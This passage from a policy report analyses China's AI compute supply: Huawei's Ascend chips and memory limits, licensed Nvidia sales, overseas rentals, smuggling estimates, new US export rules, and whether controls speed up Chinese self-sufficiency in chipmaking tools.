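which fit in 17 of Nvidia's racks. Huawei needs 160 cabinets. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

### Huawei's software

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed a customer gets. Nvidia's platform, CUDA, has improved over years as engineers at the leading AI companies have found and reported its weak points. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is harder to use. The 950 should help because it supports CUDA's style of parallel programming. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source.

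Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, told reporters that Nvidia's CUDA software had an overwhelming advantage over Huawei's CANN two years ago, but that the two are now close to parity. He said this is because leading labs increasingly write their most demanding programs in newer languages that do not depend on CUDA. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind. It says Huawei could catch up because Chinese labs short of chips have a strong reason to improve the software, but notes that these labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers in September.

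Utilization, the share of rated speed that a training run uses for the model's calculations, is a good test of the network and software together. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its new interconnect raises utilization in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, which would be equivalent to adding 75% more chips. *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (财经网, 2026) reports a larger, 2.75-fold gain for clusters of big linked systems over clusters of ordinary eight-chip servers, but that figure comes from a Huawei simulation. A record of large training runs that finished on time would be more convincing.

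### Models trained and served on Ascend

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also report that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. This shows that Ascend chips can train a large model when their designer runs the project. Outside customers find it harder. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, still trained largely on Nvidia chips, then used more Chinese chips to run the finished models.

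Ascend chips have been used to run models for longer than to train them. Huawei's engineers spent the first months of 2025 getting the 910B and 910C to keep up with demand for DeepSeek's R1 model, although most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware that September. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models, with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. According to 快科技, DeepSeek does not currently intend to train on them, even though Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, and Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order.

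Xu expects this to change in 2027. Xu says the 950DT has done very well in customers' training tests, and that the limit on its use is how many Huawei can make. DeepSeek's plans suggest at least one important customer is not yet convinced.

### The faster roadmap of September 2026

In September 2026 Huawei announced that the training version of its next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The 960PR will follow in the third quarter, one quarter early. Huawei plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

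The change makes Huawei's best chip in 2027 look much better against Nvidia's. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 17.5 times as many as the 950 but only about nine times as many as the 960. However, a chip can be ready before it is on sale in large numbers, as the 950DT shows. The 970 will be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, about four years later.

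A faster chip also doesn't increase the supply of memory. Each Ascend 960 needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 96 for the 950DT, so the HBM in 240,000 Ascend 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 Ascend 960s. Those 960s would match the computing power of 81,000 H100s, compared with 121,000 for the 950DTs, so Huawei would lose a third of its computing power by switching. Xu told reporters that the 960 could not have advanced without progress in HBM.

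Huawei cut the linked system for its Ascend 960 chip from the 15,488 chips planned in 2025 to 4,096 in the version announced in 2026. As a result, it has the same 8-bit speed as the 8,192-chip system it follows. New optical connectors save more than 550 kilowatts per system, or about 130 watts per chip. Huawei says it can join these systems into clusters of up to a million chips.

### Stacked logic dies

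Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its method of stacking logic dies, for the years after 2030, and is introducing it first in phone processors. For its 2026 phone chip, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimeter and either 41% less power or a 13% higher top speed. The power and speed gains require different voltages, so the chip cannot achieve both at once.

According to Epoch AI, the first Ascend with stacked logic will be the 990, in 2030. Accelerators are harder to stack than phone processors because they have larger dies and produce much more heat. If 70% of phone dies work, two stacked at random will both work about half the time. If only 35% of the larger accelerator dies work, two will both work about 12% of the time. Huawei could test the dies and stack only the good ones, but it would still lose some during bonding. An accelerator also draws hundreds of watts, compared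 with around 10 for a phone processor, and heat from the lower die has to escape through or around the upper one.

Export controls leave China fairly free to stack logic dies. The Austrian company EV Group and the Dutch company Besi can sell China the machines that bond dies together. Besi made 45% of its sales there in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months, according to Epoch AI. The controls do cover some tools for making the copper connections that stacks of three or more layers need. But the allies may not have to tighten the controls quickly, because Nvidia expects to stack logic in 2028, using dies from a far more advanced process.

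### What 880,000 H100-equivalents could train

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilization and the time. At Huawei's claimed 35% utilization, a year's output working together for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would perform

880,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations

using 16-bit speeds. That is about 90 times what 10,000 H100s, Belfield's figure for GPT-4's training cluster, would do in the same time.

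No Chinese company could do this run. More than 40% of the computing power is in 950PRs, which have too little bandwidth for much of the work, and Huawei divides its chips among hundreds of customers who also need them to serve users. A more realistic upper limit is the cluster of 256,000 chips that Huawei says it is deploying and testing. If these are all 950s, they have the computing power of about 129,000 H100s and could perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% utilization, or 2 × 10²⁶ at 20%. This is 7 to 13 times the GPT-4 cluster's total. The cluster is also in line with the 100,000 H100s Belfield expected for the following generation of models, but far below the million expected for the one after that.

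China could not equip many companies on this scale. One cluster of 256,000 950DTs would take four-fifths of the supply Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Liao expects six or seven Chinese labs to be training frontier models within two years, and seven such clusters would take 1.8 million chips.

### Denial, the gap and traceability

Export controls can no longer realistically deny China frontier capability if "frontier" means a fixed level of ability, but they could still keep Chinese labs from matching the best models of the day. Barnett's figure of 10,000–100,000 GPUs for a frontier model is within reach of one large Ascend cluster without any Nvidia chips, provided the software can sustain a long training run.

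Export controls are doing much better at keeping a wide gap in total computing power. Nvidia supplies about 26 times as much as Huawei if Huawei can use all its sources of memory, and nearly 200 times as much if it can use only Chinese HBM. An error of half a million chips in either direction would not change that conclusion, and neither Huawei's networks nor its new roadmap can make up for a shortage this large before 2028.

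Traceability looks much weaker. Estimates of China's production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000. Analysts have had to infer the number from sales of foreign memory, the diverted TSMC dies and leaks to the press. As Huawei replaces foreign parts with Chinese ones, analysts will learn less from allied suppliers' records about how many chips it makes.

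## Licensed sales, rented computing and smuggling

Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, but that holds Chinese companies back only if they can't get Nvidia's chips. If even 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output went to Chinese companies, they would gain about as much computing power as Huawei produces that year.

Chinese companies can buy the AI chips that the United States licenses for sale, rent time on chips in other countries, or buy smuggled chips. When one of these channels closes, buyers turn to the others. The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and dealers smuggled more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

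### Licensed sales

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the American export-control thresholds and introduced it in 2024. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring a license. Epoch AI counts these chips as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Each H20 has 15% of an H100's rated speed, so China bought roughly 1.5 million of them.

Rated speed understates how useful H20s are for running models. Washington considered the H20 weak enough to sell to China because Nvidia had cut its arithmetic speed. But the chip has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 for the H100. By bandwidth, the relevant measure for generating answers, China's 1.5 million H20s match about 1.8 million H100s, while all the Ascends that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 match 1.15 million.

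Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. McGuire calls this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chips would have helped them. On December 8 the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The timing fits McGuire's explanation, although Beijing may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

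The licensing rule for the H200 took effect on January 15, 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it allows case-by-case review only if the exporter certifies that American customers have enough supply, an independent American laboratory tests the chips, and safeguards are in place on who buys the chips and who uses them remotely. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that Washington also imposed a 25% tariff on the H200.

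The rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank. A million H200s, each with the same rated speed as an H100, would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output. They would also contain six million stacks of HBM3E, a type of memory that the United States does not let China buy separately. That is three times as many stacks as analysts expected CXMT to produce in 2026.

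McGuire considers a larger scenario, in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. China would then gain more computing power in one year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally and each put its share in a single data center, each of the four data centers would be almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

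Both figures describe possible sales, and it is unclear how many H200s have reached China. Washington has to license each sale, Nvidia has to set aside chips, and Beijing has to let its companies buy them. The H20 showed that American permission alone does not guarantee deliveries.

### Rented computing

American rules long covered shipping a chip but not using it from another country. A Chinese company needed a license to buy a restricted Nvidia chip, even through a foreign subsidiary, but could generally rent the same chip in a Malaysian data center without one. At the end of 2025, McGuire saw no evidence that a Chinese company both owned and operated any data center abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese companies instead paid to use chips that other companies owned. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia,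 according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. After the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure whether these subsidiaries still needed licenses. This led to concern that the subsidiaries had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, without permission (Quartz, 2026). On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the 2023 license requirement had applied all along, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

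Chinese companies have rented access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The report projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out in October, before Washington restricted such rentals.

The restriction followed a review that began after Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released its Kimi K3 model. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, American officials were mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips. The resulting rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

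The rule defines significant as a combined TPP score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

It is also roughly 214 B300s, or three of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Training a frontier model takes at least 10,000 GPUs, so the rule covers any rental large enough for that. Data centers linked to share work count as one. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred H100s at each of many separate sites and serve users from all of them, but it could not combine them for one training run.

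Morrison Foerster describes several other provisions:

- Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.
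- The license requirement also applies when a data center changes customers, so an operator cannot import chips for a European company and later turn them over to a Chinese one.
- Foundries must still presume that advanced logic chips are restricted, and some chip designers have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This removes much of the doubt about the foundry rule that worried members of Congress in the summer.

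The rule depends on what the supplier knows, as did the controls that failed to stop Huawei's front company at TSMC. A Chinese lab could conceal its role by renting through a company registered elsewhere. But a rental is easier to police than a sale, because the customer needs the service every day and the operator can end it at any time.

Early reports suggest the rule matters to Chinese labs. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If computing power limits how often Moonshot can release a model, doubling the interval would mean that about half the computing it uses for development is abroad. That inference is rough, and the anonymous sources may want to influence the policy. Even so, Moonshot would have no reason to expect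 such a delay if it could easily switch to Ascend chips.

Another lab, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could push the release into 2027, but it would be hard to attribute the delay to export controls alone.

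Data centers in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Such a small drop suggests other customers can take over most of the capacity, so the chips' owners may lose little by turning Chinese companies away.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, roughly as much as the American lab xAI had.

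Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because dealers moved on to Nvidia's newer B200. The average chip smuggled in 2025 had the computing power of 1.7 H100s, about three times that of the average Ascend that Huawei will make in 2026.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about what remains hidden. Epoch AI thinks that authorities and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips.

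Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. In the larger one, the Justice Department accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent it on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million worth into the country, though it implies that most of the rest went there too. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 in the company's equipment. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China. By comparison, a plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips.

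Other estimates are in the same range. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI based its model of Chinese dealers on CNAS's, so the CNAS estimate is not independent support for Epoch AI's figure.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) uses customs records as a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 each. Two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain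 that way.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers took the company's advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

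In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diversion. Nvidia earns money on a chip whether or not its buyer passes it on, so lawmakers have reason to want checks that don't depend on the company. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so enforcement has to happen before they arrive.

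Congress is considering two bills on these channels. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations, according to Chatham House. That could expose missing chips much sooner, but it wouldn't stop Chinese customers from renting chips that never move. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. That bill would address rentals by giving the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access. The November rule instead controls the supply of chips to the data center, and Morrison Foerster considers some of its claims about past rentals open to challenge.

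### Domestic chips compared with Nvidia's

The figures for the different channels cover different periods, and the one for rentals measures capacity in use, not new chips.

| Source | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 |
| H200 sales | From January 2026 | Unknown, up to 1 million |
| Rented abroad | In use in 2026 | About 1 million |
| Smuggled | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
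| Huawei's Ascend chips | 2026 | 880,000 |

Through 2025, China relied mainly on the controlled suppliers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that there were roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, almost half of them from smuggled chips and H20s. Adding Nvidia's earlier legal sales and the Ascend chips with logic dies from TSMC probably brings the share that depended on foreign suppliers well above half, not counting the computing power Chinese companies rented abroad.

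The estimates for 2026 are similar. Chinese designers should produce a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling would add 480,000 if it continues at its 2025 rate, and rented chips would add another million. Chinese designs would then supply only about 43% of the total, even if no H200s arrive. About 380,000 of the 1.1 million are Ascend chips that use foreign memory, and counting those as foreign supply lowers the Chinese share to 28%.

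These percentages are rough. Some of the rented capacity was already in use before 2026, so counting only new rentals would raise the Chinese share. Smuggling may also have slowed since the authorities disrupted several large operations. Large H200 deliveries would lower the Chinese share.

Because China depends on Nvidia, export controls could still take away a large part of its computing power. If the United States ended rentals and stopped most smuggling, Chinese companies would lose more computing power than Huawei could replace in a year. They have kept their access because suppliers or their governments allowed it or failed to prevent it, not because China found an adequate substitute.

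### Bargaining and the suppliers' unity

China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths. In July 2025 it used that control to get the United States to drop its license requirement for chip design software. Washington reversed its policy on the H20 in the same month. American firms still dominated the markets for both products, so the United States gave up these controls while they were effective.

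A coalition that can withhold an input may therefore choose to sell it, and each deal gives Beijing a reason to ask for more. If McGuire is right about the H20, Beijing turned down one concession and got a better one within months. The tariff on the H200 also gives the US government a financial interest in sales. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the tariff on a million chips would raise more than $6 billion.

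American agencies also disagree among themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but when it announced the remote-access rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

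Washington could now trade away more controls or enforce them strictly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the day before Huang's testimony, considers a course between the two more likely. Under such a mixed policy, Chinese companies planning data centers still couldn't rely on a supply of American chips, and American requests to allies would be harder to justify.

Chatham House argues that the changes in American policy have left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. The changes also weaken the case for the MATCH Act, because Washington wants ASML to give up sales of DUV machines that China uses to make inferior accelerators, while it offers to let Nvidia sell China better ones. A Dutch minister could reasonably object to a Dutch company losing these sales.

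Restricting rentals and smuggling also requires help from countries that make none of the controlled inputs. Malaysia and Singapore profit from the data centers and trading companies they host. Malaysia plans to warn its data centers about firms on American blacklists, The Business Times reports, but its government has less reason to enforce the rules strictly if the United States might relax them in its next deal with China.

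A future US government can reverse rentals more easily than sales. If a deal with Beijing allows more rentals, Washington can later cancel the licenses and operators can cut off their Chinese customers. But Washington cannot recall an H200 once it is in a Chinese data center, where it may run for years after the deal has ended.

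## Whether controls erode their own chokepoint

A Chinese company that expects to lose its American supplier has a reason to buy from a Chinese one, even if the product is worse. Critics of export controls say this gradually destroys the concentration that makes the controls work. Their erosion argument has four steps:

1. Fear of losing access turns Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers.
2. Their orders bring those suppliers money and experience, which they use to improve.
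3. The improved products become adequate substitutes for foreign ones.
4. The allied suppliers no longer hold nearly all of the supply, so withholding it achieves little.

China has wanted its own chip industry for decades, so the allies could lose their chokepoints even without controls. The argument therefore also requires that controls make this happen much sooner.

### The case that controls backfire

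For years China spent heavily on chips without persuading its own companies to buy Chinese equipment, according to Ansgar Baums in the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). A national chip fund set up in 2014 raised roughly $20 billion, and the government added $32 billion in 2019, but foreign products were still better and cheaper. Chinese technology companies that competed abroad did not want to use inferior parts. Then the controls took away their choice, and toolmakers that SMIC had largely ignored found customers. Baums doubts that any chokepoint lasts, because engineers can usually find another way to solve a problem.

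Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make a similar case with newer data in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. They put China's public funding for chips at about $150 billion since 2014, nearly three times what the United States authorized in its 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Chinese chips still met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against a government target of 70%. But Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The research firm TrendForce projects that the domestic share of China's AI chip market will reach 50% in 2026.

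Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster and brought them government support. Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips to China, but researchers at CSIS and Stimson make much the same claim.

Beijing is also pushing Chinese buyers away from foreign chips. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report that in 2024 it told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It has also discouraged purchases of American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly plans to cap how many advanced ones companies may import. In May 2024 it launched a third round of the national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. Provinces have their own plans, and in January 2026 Zhejiang set a five-year target of designing and making chips and equipment for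 7 nm to 3 nm processes.

### How much Chinese toolmakers have gained

The 35% figure counts machines, as Wang (2026) explains in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, and the rise looks smaller when measured by spending. Chinese toolmakers received only about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment in 2025, according to the research firm Jiwei, cited by 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Earlier estimates by value are 9.6% and 15% for 2023.

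| Year | Chinese share of spending on tools in China | Chinese share of machines installed in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6–15% | – |
| 2024 | – | 25% |
| 2025 | 23% | 35% |

Comparing the lowest figure for spending with the highest figure for machines would exaggerate the gain. By value, the Chinese share has risen by about half or somewhat more than doubled since 2023, depending on the starting estimate. Caixin Global (2025) reports a similar share, 21%, for the second quarter of 2025, with up to 40% in new production lines.

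이 describes the 35% as the share of all machines in Chinese factories, including old ones. That seems unlikely, because such a total changes slowly. If factories added a fifth to their stock of machines in 2025, then 85% of the additions would have had to be Chinese to raise the overall share from 25% to 35%. The figure makes more sense as a share of the machines installed that year. In that case, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one:

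(0.23 / 0.35) / (0.77 / 0.65) ≈ 0.55

Chinese factories are replacing the cheaper, easier-to-make foreign machines first. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise track worldwide sales by type of tool in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2025 Chinese companies had 12.6% of the market for machines that polish wafers flat, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, and 9.8% for deposition, but only 0.2% for lithography.

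Most of the gains also seem to be in older processes. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell acknowledge this and cite the Chinese toolmaker Naura, which reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. Experience with older chips can still help a toolmaker supply newer processes, since some machines work for several generations. But a factory needs every type of machine. Even if 70% of its tools are Chinese, it can't make chips without a lithography machine. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, reports that the flash-memory maker YMTC still depends on foreign equipment for its advanced products.

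The 50% forecast for AI chips is weaker evidence, because a domestic share can rise simply when imports fall. If Chinese buyers get 1 million domestic chips and 3 million foreign ones, and imports then drop to 1 million, the domestic share doubles from 25% to 50%, although Chinese factories make no more chips than before and buyers get half as many. The amount of computing power Chinese designers supply is a better measure of progress than their share of a restricted market. They are shipping more chips. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell count at least nine designers with more than 10,000 shipments or orders, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of a chip it compares to Nvidia's H20.

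For chipmaking tools, Chinese firms' growing market share does reflect growing output, because foreign toolmakers have kept selling large amounts to China. Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*.

### Whether the controls caused these gains

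In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen uses data up to 2024 to respond to the argument that controls erode their own chokepoint. China called for self-sufficiency in chips in a 2006 plan, and in 2015 it published detailed targets for equipment under its Made in China 2025 industrial program. Both came before the modern controls, which began in April 2018 when the United States cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE.

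The 2015 targets also make it possible to compare China's progress with what it planned before the controls.

| Target set in 2015 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Chinese makers supply half of the tools for 90–32 nm chips by 2020 | They had only 10–15% of the whole home market before the controls |
| They supply 30% of the tools for 20–14 nm chips by 2025 | They received 23% of all spending on tools in 2025, mostly for older processes |
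| China makes immersion DUV machines before 2025 | Production reportedly began in 2026 |
| China makes EUV machines before 2030 | A prototype exists but had made no working chips by late 2025 |

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell say the 35% share exceeds the Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But the 30% target that Allen lists covers only tools for making 20–14 nm chips, and those tools are harder to build than most of the tools in the 35%. In lithography, China is at least a year and a half behind its own schedule. Chen (2026), in *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*, reported the start of immersion DUV production in July 2026. Fear of American controls has not put China ahead of the plans it made without them, although those plans may have been unrealistic.

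Fear of future controls did change what some companies bought. After the ZTE case, YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time, and the company formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, which Allen takes as evidence that fear alone was enough to prompt the campaign.

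That episode supports the first step of the erosion argument, but it also makes the process hard to reverse. If YMTC responded to what Washington did to a different company, selling to YMTC again would not restore its trust. Baums concedes that China would continue replacing Western technology even if the United States lifted its chip controls. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which warns that American firms may lose market share and the money for research, also says there is "no way back" to the supply chain that existed before the pandemic. The practical question is therefore how much each additional control speeds up an effort that will continue anyway.

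Chinese industries can also advance quickly without export controls. Allen points to solar cells, where the United States did not restrict equipment and China now dominates both the cells and the machines that make them. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to improve now also serve its Chinese rivals. These cases show that continued trade can build up a competitor too, but they cannot show how China would have done with free access to American chipmaking tools, because solar cells and cars are easier industries to enter than chipmaking equipment.

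Before October 2022, American toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan factories, install machines and solve production problems, and some did research for them on advanced processes. Chinese toolmakers could buy American components and hire American experts. The controls give Chinese companies more reason to learn, but also remove some of the foreign help they learned from. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests the loss of foreign help and Chinese chipmakers' rush to stockpile foreign machines as possible explanations for the slowdown.

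Allen's figures end before the 2025 increase, which weakens any conclusion that growth has slowed for good. But causes other than the controls could explain part of that increase. 이 reports that a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment has also pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers.

Dohmen and Feldgoise found that in 2025 Chinese firms lost market share in all the main types of tools for assembly, testing and packaging, where many foreign suppliers can still sell freely. Chinese firms gained the most in ion implanters (+2.8 percentage points), which fire charged atoms into the silicon, and in deposition tools (+2.4). This pattern fits the critics' argument that controls help Chinese toolmakers, though one year of data is limited evidence.

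### Whether more orders produce better machines

Extra sales help a toolmaker improve only if it earns something from them or learns from its customers. Hsiao found that profit margins at the Chinese toolmakers mostly did not rise with revenue, and that the two biggest increases in profit came largely from items unrelated to selling equipment. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* described dozens of companies making similar products. A chipmaker that spreads its orders among ten suppliers gives each less money and experience than it would give a single supplier.

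Consolidation could solve this problem, and the government can cover losses for a long time. A young toolmaker may also gain more from working with a leading chipmaker than from the profit on its machines. Engineers learn why a machine fails by watching it run on thousands of wafers, which is hard to do in a laboratory. The critics are probably right that controls have made it easier for Chinese toolmakers to get such trials, because SMIC can no longer count on getting an American machine if it turns down a Chinese one.

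Chinese toolmakers are learning more slowly on the machines that matter most. According to CSET's earlier analysis, China's world market share rose by eight percentage points in both polishing and dry etching between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint. China can buy most of the parts for a polishing machine, but nobody will sell it the mirrors for an EUV machine, and a guaranteed customer does little to solve that problem.

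### Controls on chips create demand, and controls on tools limit supply

Controls on accelerators help Huawei find customers. A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia B300 may accept a slower Ascend, pay more for it and help fix its software. But Huawei can already sell more chips than it makes, mainly because of the HBM shortage, so in the short run the extra demand raises prices instead of output. This protected market would help Huawei more if it could make as many chips as it wanted, but it can still spend the additional revenue on factories and research.

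Controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment reduce what Huawei can make, but they also create protected markets for CXMT's memory and for Chinese equipment. This moves the incentive to build substitutes up the supply chain, toward inputs that are generally harder to copy. Banning chip sales while freely selling the machines to make them would be the worst combination, because it would give Huawei customers and help it supply them.

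Current policy on DUV lithography comes close to this, since ASML can still sell immersion machines that SMIC could use for 7 nm chips. A ban would make every Chinese chipmaker a potential customer for Aishengna, the Shanghai company that has begun making such machines, but it would also cut off about 80 imported machines a year. If Aishengna made 20 machines in 2027, 40 in 2028 and 80 in 2029, it would have made 140 in total, compared with the 240 that China would have imported without the ban. China would have 100 fewer machines by the end of 2029, even if Aishengna's were as good as ASML's and none would have sold without the ban. After 2029, the ban would help China if it had enabled Aishengna to keep growing.

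Allen argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. They frighten Chinese buyers without stopping them from importing what they need, and they encourage American toolmakers to move production abroad. In 2021 the three largest American toolmakers sold 1.6 times as much equipment in China as the United States exported there, and by 2024 the ratio was 3.1. Some Chinese customers now require foreign suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains. Washington can use the foreign direct product rule to control machines made elsewhere, but doing so requires more cooperation from other governments. American authority over the allies' combined market share could weaken even if the share itself stays the same.

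### Selling slightly inferior chips to preserve dependence

Some opponents of strict chip controls want Nvidia to sell China chips a step or two behind its best, so that Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei loses the orders and outside engineers that help it improve. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of one such chip, the H20, in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

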